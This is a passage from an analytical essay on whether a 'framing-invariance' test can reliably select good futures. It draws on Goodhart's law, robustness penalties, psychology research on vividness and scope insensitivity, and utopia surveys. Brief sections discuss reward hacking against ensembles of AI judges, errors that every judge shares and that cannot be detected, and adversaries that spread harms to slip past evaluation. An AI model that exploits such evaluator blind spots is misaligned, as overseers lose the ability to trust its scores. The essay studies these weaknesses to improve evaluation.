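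Selection backfires when *rσ* is greater than 1, because futures with higher scores are then worse on average. This takes about 1,400 framings when *r* is 0.5 and a little over 30 when *r* is 0.8. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing too hard on a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They define these by what happens as optimization continues without limit, and show that the result depends on how often extreme errors occur, so the terms fit this model only loosely.

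The column for *r* = 0 qualifies the original argument. If sensitivity is unrelated to value, it is not a reliable sign of badness, so the premise holds. Penalizing sensitivity makes the search less effective, but the search still finds futures well above average. The conclusion that a strict test is nearly useless or harmful requires the further claim that good futures are more sensitive than bad ones.

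The model is simplified in two ways. It treats *s* as following a bell curve, which allows a few futures to have a negative sensitivity, although a real spread can't be negative. It also gives every future the average lowest draw, which leaves out the chance variation that remains after *n* framings.

Ignoring luck is unfair to the test, because the test exists to stop futures from winning through one lucky description. It makes a single framing look perfect, with a result of 2.67. Suppose instead that the average sensitivity is 1.5 and that luck is put back in. A rough numerical calculation gives these results:

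- **If *r* is −0.5**, the top 1 percent chosen from a single framing have an average value of only about 0.5, because bad futures with a flattering description crowd out good ones. Ten framings raise this to more than 2.
- **If *r* is 0.5**, a single framing gives about 1.4 and ten framings give about 1.8, but a hundred give less than 1.

So a few framings improve the choice in both cases, but using a very large number is dangerous when good futures are the sensitive ones.

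### A penalty on spread

The lowest score in the toy model is an average minus a multiple of the spread. Duchi and Namkoong (2016) prove a closely related result in machine learning. In *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, they consider a system that learns from *n* examples and has a loss on each, which is higher when the system does worse. An opponent can reweight the examples, up to a limit *ρ*, to make the average loss as high as possible. The highest average loss the opponent can achieve is the ordinary average plus √(2*ρ* × variance / *n*).

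Preparing for the worst case therefore has the same effect as penalizing variation in the losses. People usually call this a variance penalty, but it grows with the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The formula is exact when the losses vary enough for the opponent to reach this worst case without giving any example a negative weight. Otherwise the true penalty is smaller.

The same algebra works for scores, except that the opponent tries to make the average low. Future B has a higher average than Future C, about 67 to 58, but a much larger standard deviation, about 37 against less than 2. If the opponent can lower each average by a quarter of its standard deviation, B falls to about 57.5 and C to about 57.6, so C wins. To lower B's average that far, the opponent only has to raise the weight of the hostile framing from 33 percent to about 45 percent. The framing-invariance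 test goes much further, since it lets the opponent put all the weight on a single framing.

Duchi and Namkoong regard the penalty as an advantage. When losses vary a lot, an average over a limited sample is a less reliable guide to how the system will do on new data. In their experiments, the penalty improved performance on rare kinds of examples and slightly worsened it on common ones. If a future's scores vary because the describers happened to try only a few framings, the same reasoning supports penalizing the spread. But Future B's scores vary because B contains both wonderful things and deaths, so they would vary just as much if someone sampled a million more framings.

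### Does sensitivity go with badness?

One could reasonably argue that bad futures are the ones sensitive to framing. A future with a terrible secret can look very good until a describer mentions the secret, and then its score drops sharply. Future A is an example. A hostile describer of a society without slaves has no such secret to reveal and can only make smaller complaints. On this view, a large gap between the best and worst framings usually means that the best framing left out something important, so the future deserves the low score the test gives it.

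The first argument on the other side is that any future very different from the present will take away some things people value, even if it is much better overall, and a describer can list those losses. Future B has deaths on expeditions, and it would also have lost whatever depends on lives being short. A future like C, which changes little and attempts little, offers fewer losses to list. Some of the worst futures are also not sensitive to framing at all. Everyone gives the famine terrible scores, and they would probably do the same for a lifeless planet.

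Evaluators will reject the famine under any sensible rule, so the value of *r* among the futures still in contention matters more than its value among all imaginable futures. That value may change as the search goes on. With Futures A, B and C all in the pool, sensitivity does not separate good from bad, since A and B are both sensitive. Once the test has removed A, the only sensitive future left is B, the best one. Early rounds of testing could therefore do a lot of good by removing obviously terrible futures, while later rounds could mostly penalize rich ones. This is a guess about how futures are distributed, and it would be wrong if the search kept producing new and better-disguised horrors.

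Nobody seems to have measured *r* for futures, and the nearest available measurement is of people. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) studied employees whose company either enrolled them in a pension plan unless they opted out or enrolled them only if they opted in. Some employees would make the same choice under both policies, and others would go along with the default. Goldin and Reck found a strong positive relationship between sensitivity to the default and preferring to be in the plan. Counting only the consistent employees would therefore have underestimated how many people wanted a pension.

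The comparison is limited because *r* describes differences between futures, while the pension study describes differences between employees. But it shows that discarding framing-sensitive answers can bias a result as well as remove noise. Goldin and Reck also argue that nobody can recover the preferences of a whole population without understanding how preference and sensitivity to framing are related. The designer of the framing-invariance test likewise has to assume something about *r* to know whether adding framings will help.

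### Which kind of Goodhart effect this is

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its connection to the goal. All four could affect a framing-invariance test.

The regressional kind appeared in the earlier example of a million candidate futures, where the highest scores came with large errors. It affects every imperfect measure. A future's lowest score might be high because the future is good, or because the describers happened to miss its worst side.

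The extremal kind appears when a measure takes values outside the range where it used to work. A street with few noise complaints is usually a pleasant place to live, but a street with none may be deserted. Similarly, having few objections may be a good sign for an ordinary future but a poor one for a future that a search has selected for having almost none.

The causal kind comes from changing something to improve the measure. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a teacher who alters students' grades, which raises the grades without teaching the students anything. A search that edits futures could cancel the expeditions in Future B to remove the objection to them. This would save thousands of lives a year and might be an improvement. But if the freedom to take such risks is part of what makes people there glad to be alive, the edit could raise the lowest score while making the future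 worse.

Finally, in the adversarial kind, someone with different goals exploits the measure, as the designer of a siren world does. To pass a framing-invariance test, such a designer might spread a harm across ten million contracts, knowing that no describer could explain it in a page.

The toy model has no adversary. Its scores depend on both true value and framing sensitivity, and Manheim and Garrabrant discuss measures with an extra cause like framing sensitivity. The extra cause worsens the regressional effect if it behaves like ordinary error, and produces an extremal effect if it behaves differently in different regions. A constant *r* is an example of the first case, and an *r* that changes sign once the obvious horrors are gone is an example of the second. A trial run on ordinary futures would reveal a constant *r* but could be badly misleading about one that changes.

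### Errors that every framing shares

The test can also accept a bad future when every framing leads the evaluator into the same mistake. Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same option under every framing prefer it, but they point out that this assumption fails if the same bias affects the choice each time. For example, someone who cannot imagine being bored in a pleasant place may approve of an eternity of rest however it is described.

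A panel that votes can choose the wrong option even if no member makes a consistent mistake. Goldin and Reck show that a majority can choose one option under every framing while a majority prefers the other, provided that a framing can push different people in different directions. Suppose 30 percent of a panel always choose *x*, 10 percent always choose *y*, 30 percent choose *x* only under the first of two framings, and 30 percent choose *x* only under the second. Under each framing, 60 percent choose *x*. But if everyone who wavers prefers *y*, then 70 percent of the panel prefer *y*.

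Adding framings and studying how much the scores differ will not necessarily uncover a shared error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for groups of AI judges that score the answers of a language model. They treat each judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a fixed offset for that judge on that question, and an error that depends on the answer. The proof then takes three steps:

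1. Choose any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Call it *h*.
2. Add *h* to the true quality of each answer, and subtract *h* from every judge's error on that answer.
3. The two changes cancel, so every judge gives exactly the same scores as before.

This gives two possible worlds with different true qualities but identical scores, so no calculation from the scores alone, including how much the judges disagree, can distinguish them. For example, if three judges give an answer 8, 7 and 9, its quality might be 8, with errors of 0, −1 and 1, or it might be 2, with errors of 6, 5 and 7. The judges differ by the same amounts in both cases.

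Framings are analogous to the judges in Afrin and Shihab's theorem. If a future scores 8, 7 and 9 under three framings, its true value could be 8, or it could be 2 with every framing inflating the score by a similar amount. The theorem is about separate AI judges whose scores share a common scale, whereas here one evaluator reads several descriptions. The cancellation still works if each score is a true value plus an error, but it is debatable whether the value of a whole future is a single number of that kind. The analogy may also understate the problem, because the same evaluator scores every framing with the same gaps in knowledge and imagination, whereas separate judges at least differ from one another.

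Afrin and Shihab also show that averaging more judges reduces their individual errors but not the error they share. If each judge's error has a shared part with a variance of 1 and an individual part with a variance of 4, averaging ten judges leaves an error with a variance of 1.4, and averaging a hundred leaves 1.04. Disagreement between the judges reflects only the individual part, so a panel can agree closely and still be badly wrong.

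Shared errors also change the toy model, which assumed that the framings were independent. If the errors of any two framings have a correlation of 0.5, the deduction for sensitivity shrinks by about 30 percent, so a hundred framings penalize a sensitive future only about as much as 16 independent ones would. This reduces the pressure toward blandness, but adding more framings will not remove the shared error.

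Detecting an error that all the judges share requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a program that checks answers to math problems. But Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single outside check looks exactly like a shared error. They propose using two outside checks whose errors are unrelated, ideally ones that work in very different ways. For a future, the checks might be a small trial community and the record of a similar past society. Trials are short and societies differ, though, so both checks could miss a harm that takes three centuries to appear, like the one in Future D.

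## How much vividness moves judgment

A search would favor hard-to-picture harms only if people object to them less than to harms they can picture. Psychologists have been testing this since the 1970s, and the effect has turned out to be smaller and less reliable than most people would guess.

### What counts as vivid

The usual definition of vividness comes from the psychologists Nisbett and Ross. Information is vivid if it tends to hold attention and excite the imagination because it is emotionally interesting, concrete, and close in time, in space or to the senses (as reported in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*).

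That definition combines several qualities that don't always occur together. For example, "A child died" has emotional content but hardly any detail, while a list of the chemicals in smoke has plenty of detail and little emotion. A story about a named patient also usually contains more facts than a death rate does, so a reader who changes their mind after the story may only be responding to the extra facts. The argument about hard-to-picture futures depends on the narrower claim that a concrete picture changes the verdict when the facts stay the same. Few experiments isolate this effect. Blondé and Girandola counted twelve ways researchers had made messages vivid, including photographs, testimonials and concrete words.

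In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) singled out a victim without describing them. Some participants in a money game lost their payment, and others could give them part of their own. The givers knew the losers only by number, yet gave more if the number had already been drawn than if the draw was still to come. In a second experiment, people gave more toward a house for a needy family when they read that the family "has been selected" than when they read that it "will be selected", though neither group learned who the family was.

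So people may give a harm more weight once it has a definite victim, even if they have nothing to picture. If so, a future that spreads its harms as small risks might draw somewhat less disapproval, whether or not vividness matters.

### Vivid messages

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments, with 7,575 participants in total, that randomly gave people a vivid or a dull version of a message. The vivid versions were more persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.39 on what people said they intended to do. An effect of 0.31 means that a random reader of the vivid version would be more favorable than a random reader of the dull one about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if vividness had no effect. Without the outlying studies, the effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22.

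Even those figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that found nothing significant and did not report their averages. The smaller studies also clustered on one side of the average, which often happens when studies that find no effect go unpublished. Blondé and Girandola tested for this bias and concluded that it was unlikely, but the *p*-values were 0.07 and 0.09, which are weak grounds for ruling it out.

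In an influential 1982 review, Taylor and Thompson had already concluded that vividness had a weak effect in laboratory studies, if any. In one experiment that Blondé and Girandola describe, people who heard a concrete version of a recorded editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, perhaps because the details distracted them from the point. In two others, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, although these had not changed their own attitudes any more than less vivid messages had. A hostile describer could also overestimate vividness and write a gripping story when a plain sentence would have lowered approval of a future just as much.

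Distance may also make every remote future somewhat hard to picture, but the theory that predicts this has replicated poorly. Construal level theory holds that people think about distant things more abstractly. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, describes an attempt to repeat 20 randomly chosen studies of the theory with 6,513 people in all, of which 19 studies failed to replicate.

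### One victim or many

The best-known evidence that a single case can sway people is the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to help a particular person than to help people known only from statistics. The effect has done poorly in recent tests. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, summarizes a working paper by Rene Bekkers and colleagues, who found that the effect had failed to replicate in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before the results are known.

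*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people. In the first, Americans read an appeal for Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families, and half of them also saw a photograph of one of the girls. Those who saw the photograph said they would give $64 on average, and those who didn't said $73, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding the girl's name, her age and a short story about her did not raise donations either, but it did make people report stronger feelings. In a study about childhood cancer, a personal letter from a child's parents produced stronger feelings but smaller donations than a description of the hospital's work.

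In the classic study, *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars each to fill in a survey, then let them donate some of the money. People who saw a picture and description of a hungry girl gave $2.83 on average, and people who read statistics about hunger gave $1.17. Among those who first read a short lesson explaining that people tend to respond more to individuals than to statistics, the averages were $1.36 for the girl and $1.26 for the statistics. The lesson seems to have made people less generous to the girl without making them more generous in response to the statistics. If evaluators reacted the same way, teaching them to ignore vivid stories might only make them harder to alarm.

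*Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues, and marks it as failed. In that attempt, identifying the victim explained none of the variation in donations, and the 95 percent confidence interval had an upper limit of 0.3 percent. Maier and colleagues used hypothetical donations, while the original study used real ones, but the field experiments that Lake mentions make it hard to attribute the whole failure to that difference.

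The research in between pointed to a small effect. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an effect of 0.10 standard deviations for a single identified victim and about zero for identified groups. Maier and colleagues reanalyzed those results and found signs of publication bias.

Even the original experiment could not have shown that vividness was responsible, because the girl's description also differed from the statistics in its facts and in the number of people it mentioned. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect,"* compared four possible causes, including vividness. The main cause seemed to be the proportion of people at risk who could be saved. Saving one girl seems to matter more when she is the only person at risk than when she is one of millions.

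Donations are an imperfect stand-in for verdicts, however, because giving costs money and withholding approval from a future doesn't. Feelings might therefore influence verdicts more easily than gifts. A 2026 meta-analysis of 124 papers by Hornsey, Spence and Chapman in *Nature Communications* found a correlation of 0.25 between empathy and giving. It also found a correlation of 0.42 between giving and how effective people thought their gift would be, but the figure dropped to 0.03 when experimenters varied the effectiveness. The correlation with empathy could also shrink if experimenters varied empathy.

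The evaluator might also be an AI model, and models may respond to vividness more strongly than people do. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) gave versions of the classic experiments to 16 language models in 51,955 trials. The identifiable victim effect averaged 0.22 standard deviations, about twice what Lee and Feeley found for people, but it varied widely between models. Some models trained to follow instructions favored the identified victim by as much as 1.56 standard deviations, while some models specialized in reasoning favored the statistical victims by up to 0.85. Asking models to reason step by step increased the effect from 0.15 to 0.41, and only telling them to reason in a utilitarian way reliably removed it. The choice of model could therefore matter more than anything about the framings.

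### The number of people harmed

People who respond to a mental picture of an event may not respond to how many times it happens. *Scope Insensitivity* recounts a study in which three groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their answers were $80, $78 and $88. The essay suggests that everyone imagined a single exhausted bird, soaked in oil, and put a price on saving it.

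This would create a problem for the framing-invariance test that has little to do with hiding harms. A hostile describer who points to one oil-soaked bird would lower people's approval of a future with 2,000 such birds about as much as their approval of a future with 200,000. A good future with a few deaths would be nearly as vulnerable to hostile framing as a bad one with many, so its sensitivity to framing would be weak evidence of its value.

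People do not ignore numbers consistently, though. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two experiments about psychophysical numbing, the tendency to value saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives are at risk. The experiments tested whether people think it better to save 4,500 people out of 11,000 or 4,500 out of 250,000. With 4,799 participants in total, both repeats of one experiment showed the numbing that Fetherstonhaugh (1997), in *Insensitivity to the value of human life*, had reported, but all three repeats of the other showed the opposite, a preference for saving the smaller proportion. Ziano and colleagues suggest several explanations, including whether people saw the options together or separately.

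How a question is asked can also restore some attention to numbers. In the Christmas experiment, Moche and colleagues used a technique called unit asking, in which some participants were asked what they would give to one child before being asked what they would give to all 20. Those participants offered the group an average of $90, compared with $47 from people asked only about the group. The photograph had made no reliable difference. Lake lists unit asking among the findings that hold up.

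### Judging one thing at a time

The results that have survived best concern features that are hard to judge on their own. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) describes an experiment with two used music dictionaries, one that looked new and had 10,000 entries, and another that had a torn cover and 20,000 entries. People who saw only one of them offered more for the first ($24 against $20), but people who saw both preferred the second. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000.

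Hsee (1998) found that people who saw a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware valued it more highly than other people valued a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw the two sets side by side valued the larger one more.

SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) describes a replication of this work with 403 people. The "less is better" effect appeared in every study the researchers repeated, with sizes of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals. There was weaker support for the reversal when people compare the options, although that ought to be the obvious part. The economist John List found a similar pattern with real money in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind* (2002), where traders bid more for ten good baseball cards than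 for the same ten plus three in worse condition.

An evaluator in a framing-invariance test is like someone who sees only one dinner set. Future B, with its long lives, shared memories and fatal expeditions, is like the large set with broken pieces. It could lose to Future C even if nobody described either in a hostile way, because a death on an expedition is plainly bad and it is hard to say how good a shared memory is. The problem is not limited to dishes, since Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) argue in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that people make nearly every judgment separately, jointly or by some mixture of the two.

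Ease of evaluation may also explain part of the effect people attribute to vividness. Without a comparison, it is hard to judge whether a four-month drop in average lifespan is terrible or trivial. A describer could fix this by adding that some familiar danger shortens the average lifespan by one month. That comparison might change people's verdict even though it includes no victim or scene.

### Trade-offs people refuse to consider

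People sometimes object to someone merely weighing two things against each other. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In one version, the million dollars for the transplant could go to other hospital needs instead. In the other, the administrator can save either Johnny or another sick child. Tetlock calls the first choice a taboo trade-off, because it sets a life against money, and the second a tragic one.

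Participants condemned the administrator for choosing the money. They also thought less of him for saving Johnny if he had taken a long time to decide. When he had to choose between two children, they thought better of him for taking a long time.

Johnny has the same name, age and illness in both versions, so the outrage must come from what the administrator was willing to compare him with, not from how vivid he is.

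Vague wording seems to lower this outrage. In his work on how politicians handle such choices, Tetlock reports that people object less when officials say only that a decision was the right thing to do, all things considered, than when they spell out how much money they weighed against how many lives. McGraw and Tetlock (2005), in *Taboo Trade-Offs, Relational Framing, and the Acceptability of Exchanges*, found that people accept some exchanges more readily when the exchanges are described as part of a friendship instead of a sale.

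A hostile describer can undo this vagueness by stating the trade-off in one sentence. But the test would then penalize futures in which people made such trade-offs openly. Any society that decides how much to spend on road safety weighs lives against money, and a describer could truthfully say that its officials let people die to save on guardrails. That sentence would be false of a second society where the same number of people died because nobody had ever drawn up a safety budget, so a search might favor the second society.

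### Damning and flattering descriptions

*Bad Is Stronger than Good* (Baumeister et al., 2001) reviewed research on relationships, emotions, learning and other areas, and concluded that bad events generally affect people more than good events of the same size. If that carries over to descriptions, one damning fact should move an evaluator more than one equally strong flattering fact.

Blondé and Girandola found that vividness changed attitudes more when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as testing for HIV. They found no reliable difference for intentions. These results don't support the idea that vividness helps damning facts more than favorable ones, though the comparison is loose because a health warning about a disease is not an attack on anything.

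Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, proposed that vividness's effect on attitudes depends on whether the information available to people is favorable. A vivid description of an expedition death might remind one reader of a grieving family and another of how brave explorers are, and the second reader could like the future more as a result. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986), they used the same idea to explain why so many experiments find no effect.

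There is some evidence that vivid information can work against its subject. Small and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were angrier at a wrongdoer, and punished them more, when the wrongdoer was identified. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* notes that identifying a victim can reduce help if people can blame the victim for what happened.

Even if flattering and damning framings moved people's judgments equally far, however, only the damning ones could lower a future's worst score.

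### Brandt and Velleman

Philosophers have argued over whether vivid information could serve as a test of what people should want. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person confronts the relevant facts repeatedly and in an ideally vivid way. A smoker, for example, might stop wanting cigarettes after dwelling on lung disease often enough. Brandt wanted a method that relied only on facts and logic, so that nobody had to assume which desires were good.

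David Velleman replied in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that there are many ways to represent the same facts vividly, and they may affect a person's desires differently. A photograph of an empty chair, a wall with thousands of names, or an explorer's last cheerful letter home could each accurately represent the deaths in Future B. If someone would still want that future after seeing the letter but not after seeing the chair, there is no single answer to what they would want after vivid exposure to the facts.

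A defender of Brandt could pick one representation as the right one, but that seems to require deciding how much the deaths ought to matter, which is the sort of judgment Brandt wanted to avoid. The defender could instead say that a desire is rational only if it survives every vivid representation, but this is very close to the framing-invariance test and has the same weakness.

The experiments bear on how much Velleman's point matters in practice. If vividness rarely changes people's minds, most desires will be the same whichever representation people are given, and his point will seldom matter. But most of the experiments compare group averages, and the letter and the chair could each move many people in opposite directions without changing the average.

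Brandt's test faces a different problem when a future has no vivid representation. Nobody can confront the four months of lost life in an ideally vivid way if there is no scene to picture. A desire for that future could count as untested, and so neither rational nor irrational. Or it could count as having survived the test, in which case hard-to-picture harms never count against anything. Brandt's account of relevance supports the second answer. He counts information as relevant only if being aware of it would change how attractive the option is or how inclined the person is to choose it, so a statistic that changes neither is irrelevant by definition.

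Framings must be true, and nobody knows whom the pollution killed, so a describer can't solve the problem by inventing a victim, such as a grandmother who dies four months before a wedding. Even if the rules allowed openly fictional examples, someone would have to choose between the grandmother and a man who would have spent those four months watching television, and Velleman's objection would apply again.

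### How large the selection effect could be

A rough calculation shows what a small vividness effect could do in a large search. Suppose that half of the candidate futures are hard to picture, that the two halves are equally good, and that the hard-to-picture ones score 0.2 standard deviations higher because they give critics less detail to criticize. That is about the effect size Blondé and Girandola found without outliers. If the scores in each half follow a bell curve, hard-to-picture futures make up about 63 percent of the top 1 percent and about 73 percent of the top one in a million, which leaves more than a quarter of the very best scores to futures that people can picture.

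The 0.2 comes from experiments that measured the effect of vividness relative to differences between people, but the calculation needs the effect relative to differences between futures. If the candidates range from famine to paradise, 0.2 is much too large. Once the search has discarded the obvious failures, the remaining futures may have similar scores, and 0.2 could be too small.

Requiring approval under every framing can also magnify a small effect. Suppose an evaluator refuses a future 2 percent of the time under a dull framing. A vivid framing that lowers the score by 0.17 standard deviations would raise the refusal rate to about 3 percent. With 50 independent framings, the future would pass 36 percent of the time if all were dull and 22 percent if all were vivid. The gap would be narrower if the framings were not independent.

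The true effect of vividness on verdicts is quite possibly close to zero, as the effect of identifying a victim on donations seems to be. If so, an evaluator would object to the pollution as strongly as to the same loss of life with an identified victim, and a search would gain nothing by making harms hard to picture. Illegible and bland futures would keep their advantages, since these don't depend on how vividly a describer writes.

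## Good futures that would fail and bad ones that would pass

The framing-invariance test can reject a good future or accept a bad one. Future B, with its long lives and fatal expeditions, and Future D, where curiosity slowly fades, illustrate these mistakes respectively, but an author can arrange invented examples to suit the argument. Real attempts to describe better worlds and real harms that met little opposition for a long time are a harder check.

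### Why a better world might shock people

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Eutopia is Scary*, imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky expects a successful future to have the same effect on anyone who arrives from the present without time to adapt, even if that future has no dark secret. A world with better customs than today's will break some of today's rules, and people who live by those rules will mind.

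He tested the idea on himself by inventing a better world in which he would feel out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it. For example, people in this world have no textbooks and don't discuss science in public, for the same reason that people today don't give away the ending of a film. The result attracted him more than anything he had proposed seriously. He concluded that he had designed his serious proposals to look "sober and safe and sane", with as little as possible for people to object to.

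That is pressure to avoid objections acting inside one person's imagination, without a search or a panel. But it is weak evidence that the shocking world was better, because he could not do it again and people are often charmed by their own inventions. Yudkowsky also warns against arguing that an idea must be right because it shocks people. Most possible changes make things worse, so only a few of the changes that would shock a visitor are improvements.

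A person can also be shocked by a future without rejecting it. His Franklin is horrified by parts of the present and still approves of the whole. If Franklin could give one verdict after a long visit, the present might well pass. Under the framing-invariance test, he would also have to approve after reading only about the customs that disgust him.

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky reports that he had several hundred people rate descriptions of utopias, some from existing writings and some his own, on a five-point scale. None averaged as high as 4. He thinks detailed utopias tend to sound dull because they have so little conflict, and homogeneous because a description can only show a few ways of living. He thinks they also sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, and so can't check for.

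One of Karnofsky's examples is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day, choose where they work, and spend the rest of their time on activities such as music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky finds that each sentence of a summary sounds like an improvement for most people, but the whole makes him picture fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. Short framings can also mislead in the opposite direction. Future B is good as a whole, but a single sentence about it could lead people to reject it.

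The utopia that scored best was described in very little detail. People could do whatever they liked if they didn't interfere with others, everyone could afford what they wanted, and everyone had good friends. Karnofsky notes that such abstract visions are hard to picture. But this one was hard to picture because the description left out the details, which a hostile describer could soon fill in. A world where people can found any community they like will contain some dreadful communities, and the describer can pick the worst. Freedom might therefore do badly under the test even if it does well in a survey.

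In a follow-up, *Visualizing Utopia*, he arranges possible utopias on a spectrum. The conservative end is the present with a few specific improvements, which sounds better than today but not inspiring. The radical end is a world that sounds closer to perfect but also more frightening. A search that ranks futures by their lowest score would tend to choose from the conservative end.

However, the survey shows only that utopias are hard to make attractive, which is a milder problem than good futures failing. An average of 3.9 out of 5 would be a fairly warm response, and someone can approve of a future without finding it exciting.

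### What people in 1775 would make of today

Karnofsky also suggests that today's world could easily sound like a horrible dystopia to most people who lived 1,000 years ago, or even 50. Suppose the search took place in 1775, and a panel of ordinary people in Philadelphia judged the present day from descriptions that contained only true sentences. The panel's verdicts below are guesses.

| Framing of the present | Likely verdict in 1775 | Is it a real fault? |
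|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one child in twenty dies before the age of five. | Approves | No |
| People can cross the Atlantic in a day. | Approves | No |
| Women vote, and have governed many countries. | Refuses | No |
| In much of Europe, most people seldom go to church. | Refuses | Disputed |
| A few governments could destroy hundreds of cities in a day. | Refuses | Yes |
| Tens of billions of animals a year live in misery on farms. | Approves | Yes |

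An evaluator who saw only flattering framings of the present might be delighted. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) points out that medieval peasants would probably take today's rich countries for Cockaigne, the mythical land where everyone stays young and has plenty to eat. But this panel would reject the present under several framings. Some of its refusals are mistakes by modern standards. Its objection to weapons is a good one, but the present would fail even if nobody had ever built a nuclear weapon.

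Whether that is a false rejection depends on whether the present is better than 1775. Karnofsky thinks today's world is probably much better on the whole than the worlds of the past. But Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. If so, the panel would have rejected the present for the wrong reasons, objecting to a framing that mentions women's votes but not to one that describes the farms.

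Letting people today grade the panel's answers is also a problem, because they will count their own customs as improvements, as people in any century would. Yudkowsky remarks that history looks like a series of changes from absurd conditions to normal ones. Child mortality largely avoids this problem, because parents in 1775 also wanted their children to live.

The panel's verdict might also depend on when in their lives its members served. Franklin owned slaves for decades, but in 1787, at 81, he became president of a Pennsylvania abolition society. He could have responded differently in middle age than in old age to the framing "Nobody may own another person."

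The world of 1775 might not have passed either. A large share of children died young, and about one person in five in the American colonies was enslaved. Any enslaved person on the panel would presumably have refused to approve it. If both the proposed future and the present fail the test, the panel still ends up keeping the present.

### Caution and its price

A defender of the test can reply that rejecting strange futures is prudent when nobody can undo the choice, because a panel can later reconsider a good future it wrongly rejected but may be stuck with a bad one it accepted. Yudkowsky's warning that most shocking changes are for the worse strengthens this reply. If only one shocking future in a hundred is an improvement, a panel that rejects all of them will be right 99 percent of the time, even if it can't tell the good ones from the bad.

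People might also judge better later. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, summarizes the philosopher's argument that future generations will probably have more insight than people do now, so people today should leave possibilities open and avoid locking in their own values. This is an equally good reason to postpone Future B and Future C, the dull world where nobody has made an important discovery in five hundred years, because an irreversible choice of either would close off the alternatives.

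The harm from refusing a good future depends mostly on how long the refusal lasts. If a panel refuses it for a century and humanity lasts a million years, the delay affects one ten-thousandth of that time. If the refusal is permanent, humanity loses the whole difference between that future and whatever it gets instead. A Philadelphia panel with a permanent veto could have kept women from ever voting.

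Moorhouse and MacAskill give a numerical example of a choice between caution and ambition. They define a eutopia as a future at least 90 percent as good as the best humanity could feasibly reach. In a "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people at a time live happy, free and peaceful lives on a restored Earth or beyond. A safety-focused option has a 90 percent chance of leading to the common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of eutopia and a 5 percent chance of extinction. An upside-focused option has a 70 percent chance of eutopia, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a dystopia.

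They also set out three views about value, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Treating eutopia as the best feasible future and the dystopia as the worst gives these expected values:

| View | Common-sense utopia | Dystopia | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad both grow without limit | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Good and bad both have a limit | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
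| Only good has a limit | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

Caution is obviously right on the view in the last row, but on the view in the top row it achieves about a twelfth of what the bolder option would. Someone who is unsure which view is correct can't simply average the rows, because the views may not measure value in comparable units. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that plausible ways of comparing them give different answers about which option is best. They also warn that a society can become so afraid of moral error that it turns overbearing or paranoid and stifles the freedom that progress needs.

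Another way to keep caution from ruling out good futures is to move in small steps. Franklin is shocked because he skips two centuries. If a new panel had met every 25 years since 1775 and judged only the next 25, ten panels in a row might have approved the changes that led to the present. But panels that judge small steps would also approve a gradual loss. In Future D, the number of people who pursue impractical questions falls by about 22 percent every 25 years, and each new panel would treat the lower number as normal.

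### Pleasant futures with something missing

A harm can be hard to picture because it is the absence of a good, arrives slowly, is spread thinly, or has no name. In the first case, the good never comes to exist, so there is no moment when anyone loses it.

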